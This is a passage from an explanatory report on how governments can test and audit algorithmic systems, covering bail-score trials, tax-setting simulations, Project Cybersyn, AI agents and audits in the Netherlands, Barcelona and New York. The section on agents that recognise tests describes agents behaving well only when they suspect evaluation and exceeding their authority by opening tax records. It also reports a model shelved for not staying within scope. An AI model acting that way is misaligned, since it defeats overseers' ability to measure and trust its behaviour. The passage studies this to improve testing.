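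A retrospective test could have revealed the first problem, but not how commissioners would respond to the score or whether their new decisions would change defendants' behavior. A proposer with only good retrospective results might have promised that changing these decisions would reduce crime, even though they hardly affect it.

### What one trial leaves open

Dane County is a single site with few commissioners, and it already gave signature bonds in three quarters of cases. A county that jails many more people might benefit more from the same tool, or might ignore it.

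Violent crime is also too rare for a trial of this size to provide much evidence about it. In the interim data, 49 people in the group without the score and 60 in the group with it committed a violent crime. A trial would need about 8,000 people in each group, several times as many as Dane County had, to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 5 per cent.

The same commissioners also handled both groups. If seeing the score in half their cases led them to apply the tool's criteria in the other half, the groups would become more alike and the trial would understate the tool's effect. The researchers limited this risk in the interim analysis by using only each person's first case, and found no sign of the problem. They also had to assume that the score affected defendants only through the commissioner's decision. At a hearing covered by PBS Wisconsin, the commissioner called the choice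 "a close call" and said in front of the defendant that he would go along with the assessment. Hearing this could change how a defendant behaves, though it probably doesn't.

The way officials use a score may also change over time. A commissioner might check it carefully in the first month and hardly at all in the twentieth, or stop trusting it after one bad case. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers such effects and distinguishes several trial designs. In Dane County, the same officials handled cases with and without advice. An agency could instead assign whole offices to one arrangement, which keeps the groups separate, or have offices start using the system at different, randomly chosen times. Either design makes changes easier to track but needs many offices.

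On 3 January 2020, the county began printing the score for all eligible defendants in custody, four years before the final results came out. A county manager had announced the change in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019).

### When people and AI do better together

A larger body of experiments can help show whether Dane County is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that results on different scales can be compared.

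| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but relying on either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would usually have worked better still. A vendor could therefore accurately quote the first row, and a critic the second.

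Two tasks from one study show the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If they are right, oversight works worst where the case for automation is strongest, and a safeguard that works with today's system may fail with a more accurate one.

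Results vary widely around these averages, and Dane County doesn't fit them well. The judge there made fewer needless demands for cash than the tool, yet the two together did not clearly do better than the judge alone. Many of the experiments used students or online workers on short tasks, and all of them measured only performance, not the value of having a person who can explain the decision or listen to an unusual story.

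All of these experiments also predate current language models. Trials that randomly give officials a language model's advice on real cases seem to be rare or nonexistent, and two recent studies of related questions can't replace them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study conducted with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help trace themes through a family's file but could not reliably pick out which notes mattered to the goals for the family, especially in complex cases. A caseworker who reads only the notes a model selects may have no way of knowing what it left out.

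The other study, *Street-Level AI* (2025), compared language models' rankings of homeless households with official scores and with caseworkers' decisions about who got intensive help. In one dataset, an official score predicted those decisions moderately well, at 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while the models scored between 0.51 and 0.62. In the other two datasets, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than guessing. However, a model that disagrees with caseworkers isn't necessarily wrong, and nobody in this comparison received advice from a model.

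### Designing better oversight

Defenders of automation can instead conclude from all this that the machine should decide more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, covers simulations like the one with New York's bail records, in which algorithms did better than judges. In one of them, even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, perhaps because it applied their standards more consistently. But these are simulations of other tools in other places, and the review also reports the Dane County result, in which the tool alone was unnecessarily harsh.

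Defenders of oversight reply that most agencies have never designed it properly, but just put a score on a screen and tell staff to use their judgement. Green accepts that better designs could help. The most promising one he mentions is having officials record a preliminary decision before they see the machine's advice. They then have to read the file, and if the machine disagrees with them, they have a reason to look again. In experiments, this kind of prompt has improved how people use algorithms.

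Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. This could prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the machine the easiest choice, so officials may defer to it more. An agency that worries more about rubber-stamping could require a reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official agrees with the machine.

A third option is to divide the work, so that the machine does only the parts it is better at. An agent could check a claimant's arithmetic, for example, while a caseworker judges whether her explanation is believable. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more research on this, but they found only three experiments that tried it, and the average gain was too uncertain to rely on. Another option is to show advice only in selected cases. The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found for Dane County was to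 show the score only for defendants with several high risk ratings, but even that would have prevented only about one mistake in 100 cases.

Green doubts that any design can solve the problem completely. Agencies usually adopt a system because they think it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This objection is strong when the staff and the system have the same information, but weaker when the staff have information the system lacks, such as what a claimant said in an interview.

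A welfare office could test whether oversight works by randomly dividing its applications into three groups. Caseworkers would decide the first group without a score, see the score from the start in the second, and record their own view before seeing the score in the third. Investigators who don't know which group a file came from would then check a random sample of decisions from each. The office should also measure how long each arrangement takes. Caseworkers who read the whole file before seeing the score do nearly as much work as they did without the machine, so the most credible form of oversight may also remove most of the promised savings.

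## Testing proposals that have no past records

A welfare office can test a score against old files and compare it with caseworkers' judgments. But no country has let a machine set its taxes, run its whole economy or take over a ministry, so anyone who proposes such a plan has no comparable cases to test it against.

Records of the present system are of limited help in testing a new one. Suppose a government taxes income at 20 per cent and wants to know what would happen at 45 per cent. Its files show how much people work at 20 per cent, but at 45 per cent some would work less, retire early or ask for payment in cash. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data may disappear when a policy changes, because people respond to the new policy. The problem is greater for a plan to reorganise a whole society, which would change nearly everything that people respond to.

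Parts of a large plan may still have records. For example, a proposer could run Fresco's automated irrigation on one farm and compare the results with those from the farmer's own schedule. A proposer should test such parts first, because they are cheap to test and the plan depends on them. For the rest, the proposer can simulate the plan, pay volunteers to live under its rules for a short time, or look for an earlier attempt.

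### Taxing simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), from the software company Salesforce, describes a simulation in which a program sets taxes. On a small grid, 4 or 10 simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Workers differ in building skill, which determines how many coins they earn from a house. Each worker's score rises with coins and falls with labour, and each extra coin adds slightly less than the one before. A simulated government, called the planner, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers.

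The programmers did not write rules for how workers behave or what the tax rates should be. Workers and planner both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn a higher reward. The learning has two levels, workers and planner, and goes roughly like this:

1. The workers learn to gather, trade and build while labour costs them little and there are no taxes.
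2. They face random tax rates, so that they learn to respond to many different schedules.
3. The planner starts to learn. It tries a schedule, the workers adjust, and the planner's reward depends on how well their society does.
4. Both levels go on adapting to each other.

The order matters because a planner that learned from the beginning would evaluate taxes by the reactions of workers who hadn't yet learned to earn a living.

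The designers had to define "how well their society does," and they tried two measures. One is an average of the workers' welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The other is productivity multiplied by equality. Suppose one schedule produces productivity of 100 and equality of 0.5, and another produces 80 and 0.7. The second schedule has the higher product, 56 compared with 50, but a designer who cared only about productivity would prefer the first.

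For comparison, Zheng and colleagues used a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from elasticity, which is how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. The formula is right for a simplified economy in which everyone makes a single decision about how much to work, and nobody's decision affects anyone else. In such an economy with 100 workers, the AI Economist arrived at almost the same rates. This was a sensible first check, because a method that gets a known answer wrong can't be trusted on other problems.

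In the world with trading and building, the AI Economist did better than the formula:

| Goal | Gain over the Saez formula, 4 workers | Gain over the Saez formula, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of welfare | 8% | 2% |
| Productivity × equality | 12% | 8.6% |

Zheng and colleagues made the baseline strong by trying many values for the elasticity and giving the formula the one that worked best. In one version this was about 3, although the usual way of estimating elasticity from the simulated tax records would have given 0.87. The formula still did worse, partly because it doesn't account for trade. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone from the least skilled workers, who then earned less even though the higher rate didn't apply to them.

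High earners in the simulation also learned on their own to avoid tax by earning more in some years and less in others. This worked because the AI Economist, on average, set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on the incomes just above them. For example, if the tax were 10 per cent on the first 50 coins, 60 per cent on the next 100 and 10 per cent on anything more, a worker who earned 150 coins in each of two years would pay 130 in total. If she earned 300 in one year and nothing in the other, she would pay 80. A finance ministry could use a simulation to look for such loopholes in a draft law without having to trust the tax rates the AI Economist sets.

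#### How far simulated workers resemble real ones

Zheng and colleagues say that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt to every new tax. This is true inside the grid, but the workers can respond only by moving, gathering, trading, building or doing less. They can't emigrate, hire an accountant, hide income or vote the planner out. If real people would do any of these things, the best tax in the simulation may be a bad tax outside it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that the ranking of the taxes depends on which goal the designers chose. The Saez formula, for instance, always did better than a version of the US federal tax when the goal was the weighted average of welfare, but often did worse when the goal was productivity times equality.

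The results also depend on the layout of the grid. In some versions, water divides the workers into two groups and one side has more resources. The best tax in those versions depended on which workers lived on the richer side. Zheng and colleagues reasonably see this as evidence that their method adapts well, but it also means that a government would have to know which simulated world its country resembled before using any of the tax rates.

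They say that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also does not endorse using its AI's policies for actual policymaking.

### Real players, small stakes

A laboratory experiment uses real people instead of simulated ones. For *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recruited people in Britain and the United States to play an online investment game in groups of four. Each player could earn up to £8. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among them.

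Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others have 2 each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three traditional rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins a player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of her own coins a player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

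All three have drawbacks. Equal shares reward people who put in nothing, and contributions fell over time. Paying by coins keeps the inequality the players started with. Paying by fractions gives the richest player 2.5 coins back for the 5 she put in, so she has little reason to contribute.

The researchers wanted an AI system to find a rule that players would prefer. They first recorded people playing and trained virtual players to imitate how those people contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that would win the most votes from the virtual players. New human players tried that rule, and the researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeat the search.

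In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted. The more votes a rule got, the more likely it was to apply in extra paid rounds, so players had a reason to vote for the rule they preferred.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins | 60.8% |
| In proportion to fractions | 54.5% |
| Decisions by human referees | 63.3% |
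| A rule trained on purely rational virtual players | 57.2% |

The AI's rule resembled payment by fractions, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It got only 47.4 per cent of the votes against payment by fractions when the richest player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each, though chance could explain the gap. The human referees were 61 former players with about an hour of training, and they were tested on only one distribution of coins. Outperforming them is a respectable result, but it doesn't show that the AI would do better than a finance ministry.

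The last row of the table matters for the AI Economist too, because its simulated workers are also purely rational. Koster and colleagues had an AI design a rule for virtual players who simply maximised their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players. In games with real people, the richer players soon stopped contributing, and the group as a whole earned less. When everyone started with the same amount, the two AI rules did about equally well. Rational simulated players were therefore good enough for one version of the game but misleading for the others, and the researchers could only find out which by testing the rules on real people.

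#### A simple rule that players preferred

A later experiment, reported by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a harder game in which the common pool could run out. Each group of four started with 200 units in the pool. In each of 40 rounds, a planner handed out units and the players chose how many to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could never hold more than 200, and once it was empty it stayed empty.

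When the planner handed out equal amounts, players kept too much and the pool usually collapsed. When it gave in proportion to what each player had just returned, a player who once returned nothing got nothing from then on. All four players were still taking part at the end in 5 per cent of games with equal handouts, none with proportional ones, 30 per cent with a half-and-half mix of the two rules, and about 36 per cent with an AI planner. Players also took home far more in total with the AI planner than under any of these rules. The AI typically cut off people who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer.

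The AI's policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The planner divides a certain share of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to past returns, and the equal share rises as the pool fills:

equal share = (units in the pool ÷ 200)²²

At 180 units, the rule distributes only about 10 per cent of the pool in equal amounts. That share rises to 57 per cent at 195 units and 100 per cent when the pool is full. In one experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI. In another, a retrained AI produced higher total earnings but more inequality. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. A government that is offered an opaque system could ask its vendor for a rule that fits on a page, then measure how much worse it performs than the full system.

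Simulations with the virtual players in this study also correctly predicted how real groups would do under the simple rule, although the players had been trained on games without it. For any simulation, a proposer should likewise supply a forecast made before a trial with new people, and then the trial's result. The 2021 results for the AI Economist come only from simulated workers.

We can learn little about a country from even a good forecast for this game. The players were strangers who met for about half an hour and had little to lose. They couldn't talk, form a party, move away or change the rules. A bad result is also hard to apply to a country. Equal handouts might do better among neighbours who can talk, since talking makes people more cooperative in games like this.

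The Democratic AI paper also acknowledges that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. It says that its results do not imply support for "AI government", and that elected people should remain in charge of carrying out policies. The 2024 paper similarly refers to "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers".

### Chile's unfinished experiment

Supporters of computer planning often point to Project Cybersyn, which President Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile worked on from 1971 to 1973. The government was nationalising industry quickly and needed help managing it. According to the historian Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the project began when Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant. Beer specialised in applying cybernetics, the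 study of control and communication in machines and living things, to companies.

The project had four parts. The table draws on Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014) and on *Project Cybersyn* (2022), critical online notes about her book.

| Part | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A telex network (machines that send typed messages) | Factories report their figures to Santiago every day | The government used it regularly |
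| Statistical software on one large computer | Spot unusual figures and warn the factory, then tell its superiors if the problem continues | It ran, but its warnings came too late to be much use |
| An economic simulator | Let officials try out policies | It never got past the experimental stage |
| An operations room | Show officials the state of the economy | The team built a prototype, whose screens displayed hand-drawn slides |

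The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when an association of 40,000 truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. Officials exchanged about 2,000 messages a day to learn which roads were open and where fuel and food were needed. One official later said the network let the government coordinate its 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of the strike. But people read the messages and made the decisions, and according to the notes in *Project Cybersyn*, the statistical software played no part. The strike ended with a political compromise that brought military officers into the cabinet.

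After the strike, the government received a daily production report based on figures a few days old. Earlier statistics had taken six months. This is probably the best evidence in the project's favour, but it shows only that officials had faster information, not whether they made better decisions with it.

The simulator did worse. When its developers tested it on national statistics, the results were not what they expected, and they blamed delays in the statistics. They may have been right. They could have checked by running the simulator on an earlier year for which complete figures had arrived. If it had still got that year wrong, delays would not have been the whole explanation.

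On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, and Cybersyn ended with his government. Medina considers it impossible to say how the complete system would have affected Chile's revolution. Even two more years might not have settled the question. Strikes, rising wages, inflation, falling copper prices and an American financial blockade all affected production at the same time, and there was no comparable economy without Cybersyn to serve as a baseline. Advocates of planning can't use the strike, nor critics the coup, to settle whether computers can run an economy.

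Even then, the government could have tested the narrower question of whether the warnings reduced lost production. The team planned to connect more than a hundred enterprises in stages, so the government could have chosen at random which ones joined first and compared how many days of production each group lost. This comparison could not have tested central planning, because every factory belonged to the same economy.

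To protect each factory's independence, Beer wanted it to have time to solve its own problem before anyone above it found out. In practice, the project's staff told the factory and its superiors at the same time. Checkers would miss a change like this if they read only the system's design, so they also have to watch what the staff do.

### Testing AI agents

AI agents already exist, so a proposer can test them directly, though not yet at running a ministry. In the OECD paper *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, a group of government officials think that agents could be very useful to governments but are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe. These views are the officials' own and not necessarily those of the OECD.

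The officials also don't expect agents to develop the same way everywhere, because countries differ in their laws, administrative traditions and technical skills. The UAE's plan may eventually produce useful records, but another country would still have to test the agents in its own offices.

#### From half of tasks to millions of decisions

Evaluators often rate an agent by the length of the tasks it completes half of the time. This rating is useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent is reliable enough for an office. An agent that succeeds at half of all four-hour tasks might succeed at 95 per cent of ten-minute tasks, or at 99.9 per cent. A ministry that makes two million short decisions a year would have 100,000 mistakes at the first rate and 2,000 at the second.

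Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose an agent handles a benefit claim in ten steps and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and it never corrects one, it gets only about 90 per cent of claims completely right. To get 99.9 per cent of claims right, it would need to get each step right about 99.99 per cent of the time. Agents can notice and repair some of their own mistakes, so the real figures may be better. A test should therefore measure how many whole claims the agent gets right, as well as how many steps.

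Using several agents helps only if they make different mistakes. If three agents each get 90 per cent of claims right and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time. But three copies of one model may all misread the payslips of people with two jobs. The majority is then no better than one agent, and those people get a wrong decision every time they apply. An average success rate doesn't show this, so the office needs to look at which cases failed as well as how many.

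A shadow run also works less well for an agent than for a score. Suppose the agent would have asked an applicant for a bank statement, but the clerk who handled the case asked for a payslip. Nobody knows what the applicant would have sent the agent, so the test can't fairly judge the agent's later steps. The office could have another program play the applicant, but it would then need evidence that the program answers as real applicants do. The AI Economist has the same problem with its simulated workers.

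#### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a simple scoring model, an agent may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Developers and outside researchers have found that some language models can often tell a test from ordinary use.

Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1 per cent of real cases, for example by opening tax records it has no permission to see. It recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, it would fail to recognise only 100, so the office should expect to see about one violation instead of the ten that the true rate would produce. The office would conclude that the agent exceeds its authority in one case in a thousand, and would expect 1,000 violations in a million real cases when there would be about 10,000.

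The possibility that an agent suspects a test weakens good results much more than bad ones. If an agent breaks its limits even when it may suspect a test, the office has a strong reason to keep it out of service. In September 2026, according to press reports, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Tests can therefore find serious problems, and a developer can act on them before release. A model that passed the same tests would deserve some trust, but less than its score alone would justify.

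An office can make its tests harder to recognise by sending invented applications through the normal channel, mixed in with real ones. Staff would then intercept any payment or letter that results. The invented applicants would also need believable records. An agent that looks one of them up in the tax system and finds no record of a job, address or bank account has good evidence that the applicant is invented.

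## Independent audit

In most of the tests described so far, the office that wants the system makes the important choices, such as which old files to score or which invented cases to give an agent. An independent audit is an examination by a body that did not build the system, does not sell it and does not want it, and that has enough access to reach its own findings. An auditor may repeat the office's tests, but can also check things the office never considered. For example, an office that has spent a year improving its model's accuracy may not have checked who can change the model or whether the vendor must announce updates.

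### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, in Dutch the Algemene Rekenkamer, examines how the national government spends money and carries out policy. In 2022 it audited nine algorithms, each from a different public body. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) is the full report, and the audit went roughly like this:

1. Scope. The Court chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to be badly managed. They ranged from a decision tree for state pension applications to a police program that predicts where and when crime is likely.
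2. Criteria. The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court had written some the year before, in consultation with public bodies. They cover governance (who is responsible for what), the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. Ethical principles such as fairness apply to all four areas.
3. Access. The auditors worked through a list of questions with each body. For an algorithm that screened applications for Covid subsidies, they also interviewed staff and studied internal documents to see how it fitted into the work.
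4. Tests. They rated the remaining risk on each important element, such as bias in the data or control over who can log in. A high risk on a single element was enough to fail an algorithm.
5. Report. The Court published the results for each named body and sent them to both houses of parliament.
6. Response. The responsible state secretary replied, and the Court printed her reply with its own comments.

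Three of the nine algorithms met the requirements. One helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to addresses, and one alerts municipalities to benefit payments that may need checking. All three are technically simple. The algorithms for housing benefit, Covid subsidies and state pensions failed mainly on IT management, because the bodies using them could not show that only the right staff had access. The algorithms used by the police, the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data fell short in several areas.

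The identity office used a vendor's program to judge the quality of passport photos. The contract with the vendor had no clear terms on the algorithm, so the office could not check whether the program still worked properly. If the program rejected more good photos of people with dark skin, for example, the office might not have noticed.

A failed audit of this kind means that a body had poor control over its algorithm, but it doesn't show that anyone received a wrong decision. Most of the bodies had never checked for bias, so the Court could not rule it out. The Court also warned against generalising from its results, because it had deliberately chosen risky algorithms. The audit left out systems still in a pilot, so it did not check algorithms before adoption, though an agency could use the same criteria to do so.

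#### What followed

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the audited bodies on the shortcomings and to inform parliament. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions.

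According to the Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), the identity office replied that it had already fixed the problem with checking its supplier and that nobody had complained about the algorithm. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since someone whose photo is rejected will probably just have another one taken.

The police objected to one of the criteria. The Court had marked them down for not writing a data protection assessment for their crime prediction system. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in an official answer (2022) that police data come under a separate law, and that the police had concluded this law did not require an assessment. If they were right, the Court had used the wrong standard on that point. An auditor can avoid such disputes by agreeing with the agency beforehand which laws apply. But the objection doesn't affect the Court's separate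 finding that the police did not check the system for bias.

The Netherlands Court of Audit cannot order a body to switch off an algorithm, but it can follow up with further audits. Its 2024 survey of AI in central government found 433 systems in use or already tested, about half of them without a proper risk assessment, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5 per cent were in the public register, according to the Court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). The Court's report on the justice ministry for 2025 includes a section on another police algorithm, iTrechter.

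### How much the auditor can see

An auditor's findings depend heavily on what the agency and its vendor allow her to examine.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Missing tests, unclear responsibilities, claims without evidence | Whatever the writers left out or got wrong |
| Queries to the system | Wrong or unequal results on cases the auditor chooses | Rare failures, and the causes of the failures it finds |
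| Code and data | Faulty inputs, leakage, biased training records, weaknesses inside the model | What staff do with the output |
| The working organisation | Whether staff check the output, and what happens to the people affected | Faults inside a vendor's model, unless the auditor also has its code |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. With "black-box" access, auditors can only query the model. With "white-box" access, they have full access to its internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how developers built and deployed the model, including its training data.

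The main difficulty with queries is the number of possible inputs. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible combinations of answers. If a fault affects one combination in 100,000, an auditor who tries 100,000 combinations at random still has a better than one in three chance of missing it, while an auditor who can read the code may find it in an afternoon. Queries are also a poor way to learn why a system failed. Developers who know an auditor's questions can also adjust the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

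Access to the inside of a neural network, such as a language model, allows more powerful tests. An auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it regains a harmful ability that its developer tried to remove, or study its internal representations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A thousand neutral answers would be some evidence that it doesn't, but finding no trace in the model's internal state of whether the user was liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

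*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. Query access also works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum may not be sufficient. The value of deeper access also depends on the system. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, was simple enough to read without advanced techniques, and an auditor would have learned more from the case files and the caseworkers.

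Developers often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest several precautions. Auditors can run tests through a remote connection that doesn't let them copy the model, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can require confidentiality, as they do in financial auditing. Developers can also give auditors a mock model and mock data to write their tests with, then run those tests on the real model and data. Lighthouse Reports' remote analysis in Amsterdam worked in a similar way.

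The paper also recommends that auditors disclose what access they had. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether auditors who reported "we found no bias" spent a week examining case files or an hour reading promotional material. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may reassure regulators who would otherwise have looked more closely.

### Who hires the auditor

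An auditor with full access may still be lenient with a client she wants to keep. Her independence depends on who selects her, who pays her, who can dismiss her and who may publish her findings. The table compares the Dutch audit with an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona and the audit that New York City requires of employers who use hiring software.

| | Netherlands | Barcelona | New York City |
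|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The law gives the Court the job, and the Court picks the algorithms | A research project, with the agency's cooperation | Usually the employer or the vendor |
| Who pays? | The national budget | An EU research grant | Usually the employer or the vendor |
| Who can end the work? | Only the Supreme Court can dismiss the Court's members | The agency, by withholding its records | The employer, by hiring someone else next year |
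| Who publishes? | The Court | The auditor | The employer, in summary form |

The auditor's right to publish matters because an agency could otherwise hire several auditors and publish only the most favourable report. If one auditor in five would pass a certain bad system, an agency that hires three has about an even chance of getting at least one pass. To prevent this, a government could require the agency to register each audit before it starts. The auditor could then publish whatever she finds, after giving the agency a few weeks to point out errors.

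Public funding can still restrict an audit's scope. The Barcelona grant limited the audit to bias and fairness, so nobody assessed privacy or reliability quantitatively, even though the auditors had identified privacy as a possible risk.

Financial auditing shows that rules can reduce conflicts of interest even when the audited company pays the auditor. Casper and colleagues describe how auditors of listed companies in the United States must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and obey legal limits on conflicts of interest. A government could go further with its own systems by choosing auditors at random from an approved list and paying them from a central fund.

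### From vacancy to shortlist in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. An employer sends in a vacancy, and an analyst at the agency turns it into search terms. TalentClue, a commercial platform, returns a list of candidates. The analyst then chooses a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), who works for the auditing company Eticas, audited this whole process in *Applied and Filtered*, dividing it into seven stages. The data are about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

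Overall, women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell then compared the shares of women and men who reached a shortlist for different kinds of job. Her main measure is the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, but EU and Spanish law have no equivalent threshold.

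| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gaps were in the better-paid and full-time jobs. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 a year lower than those for men, and this gap existed within 15 of 20 sectors.

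The auditors found an even larger problem when they compared the candidates with the city's workforce. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the workforce, but none appeared in the records. The auditors could not tell whether these people had never registered, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them from the dataset. A test of the matching software on its own records would probably have missed this, because it can't measure how the software treats people who are missing from those records.

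The audit could not establish what caused the gaps either. The records had no information about candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24 per cent did not list a gender. TalentClue's vendor did not disclose its matching method to the agency or the auditors, and analysts kept no record of their search terms. The same person can also appear in many records, so statistical tests that treat each record as independent make the results look more certain than they are.

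The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone fell by half over the same period, which by itself would have reduced the gap to about 3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved too. An audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the other. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring between audits, which is sensible, though her company could benefit from this advice.

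### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, shows what can happen when a law makes audits compulsory, although it covers employers' decisions about job applicants and staff rather than a government's decisions about the public. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had an independent bias audit within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no pass mark.

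In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. Galdón-Clavell reports that only 5 per cent had posted one. She describes all 391 as covered by the law, but outsiders can't easily check this, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The employers that posted no audit may therefore include some that broke the law and some that had nothing to audit.

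Of the audits that employers did post, 96 per cent reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been reasonably fair, or employers with bad results may not have posted them. The figures are therefore not enough to support Galdón-Clavell's conclusion that the law fails to detect the disparities it was meant to prevent. This ambiguity is still a serious weakness in a law intended to inform the public.

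The New York State Comptroller's office audited the law's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The small number is unsurprising because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software was involved.

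A government that requires audits of its own agencies could close the gap in Local Law 144 fairly cheaply. Each agency would have to publish either an audit or a signed statement that none of its systems needs one, and an outside body would check a random sample of both. The government should also decide in advance what happens after a bad result. Otherwise an agency could publish an audit showing an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the system.

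### Auditors of AI developers

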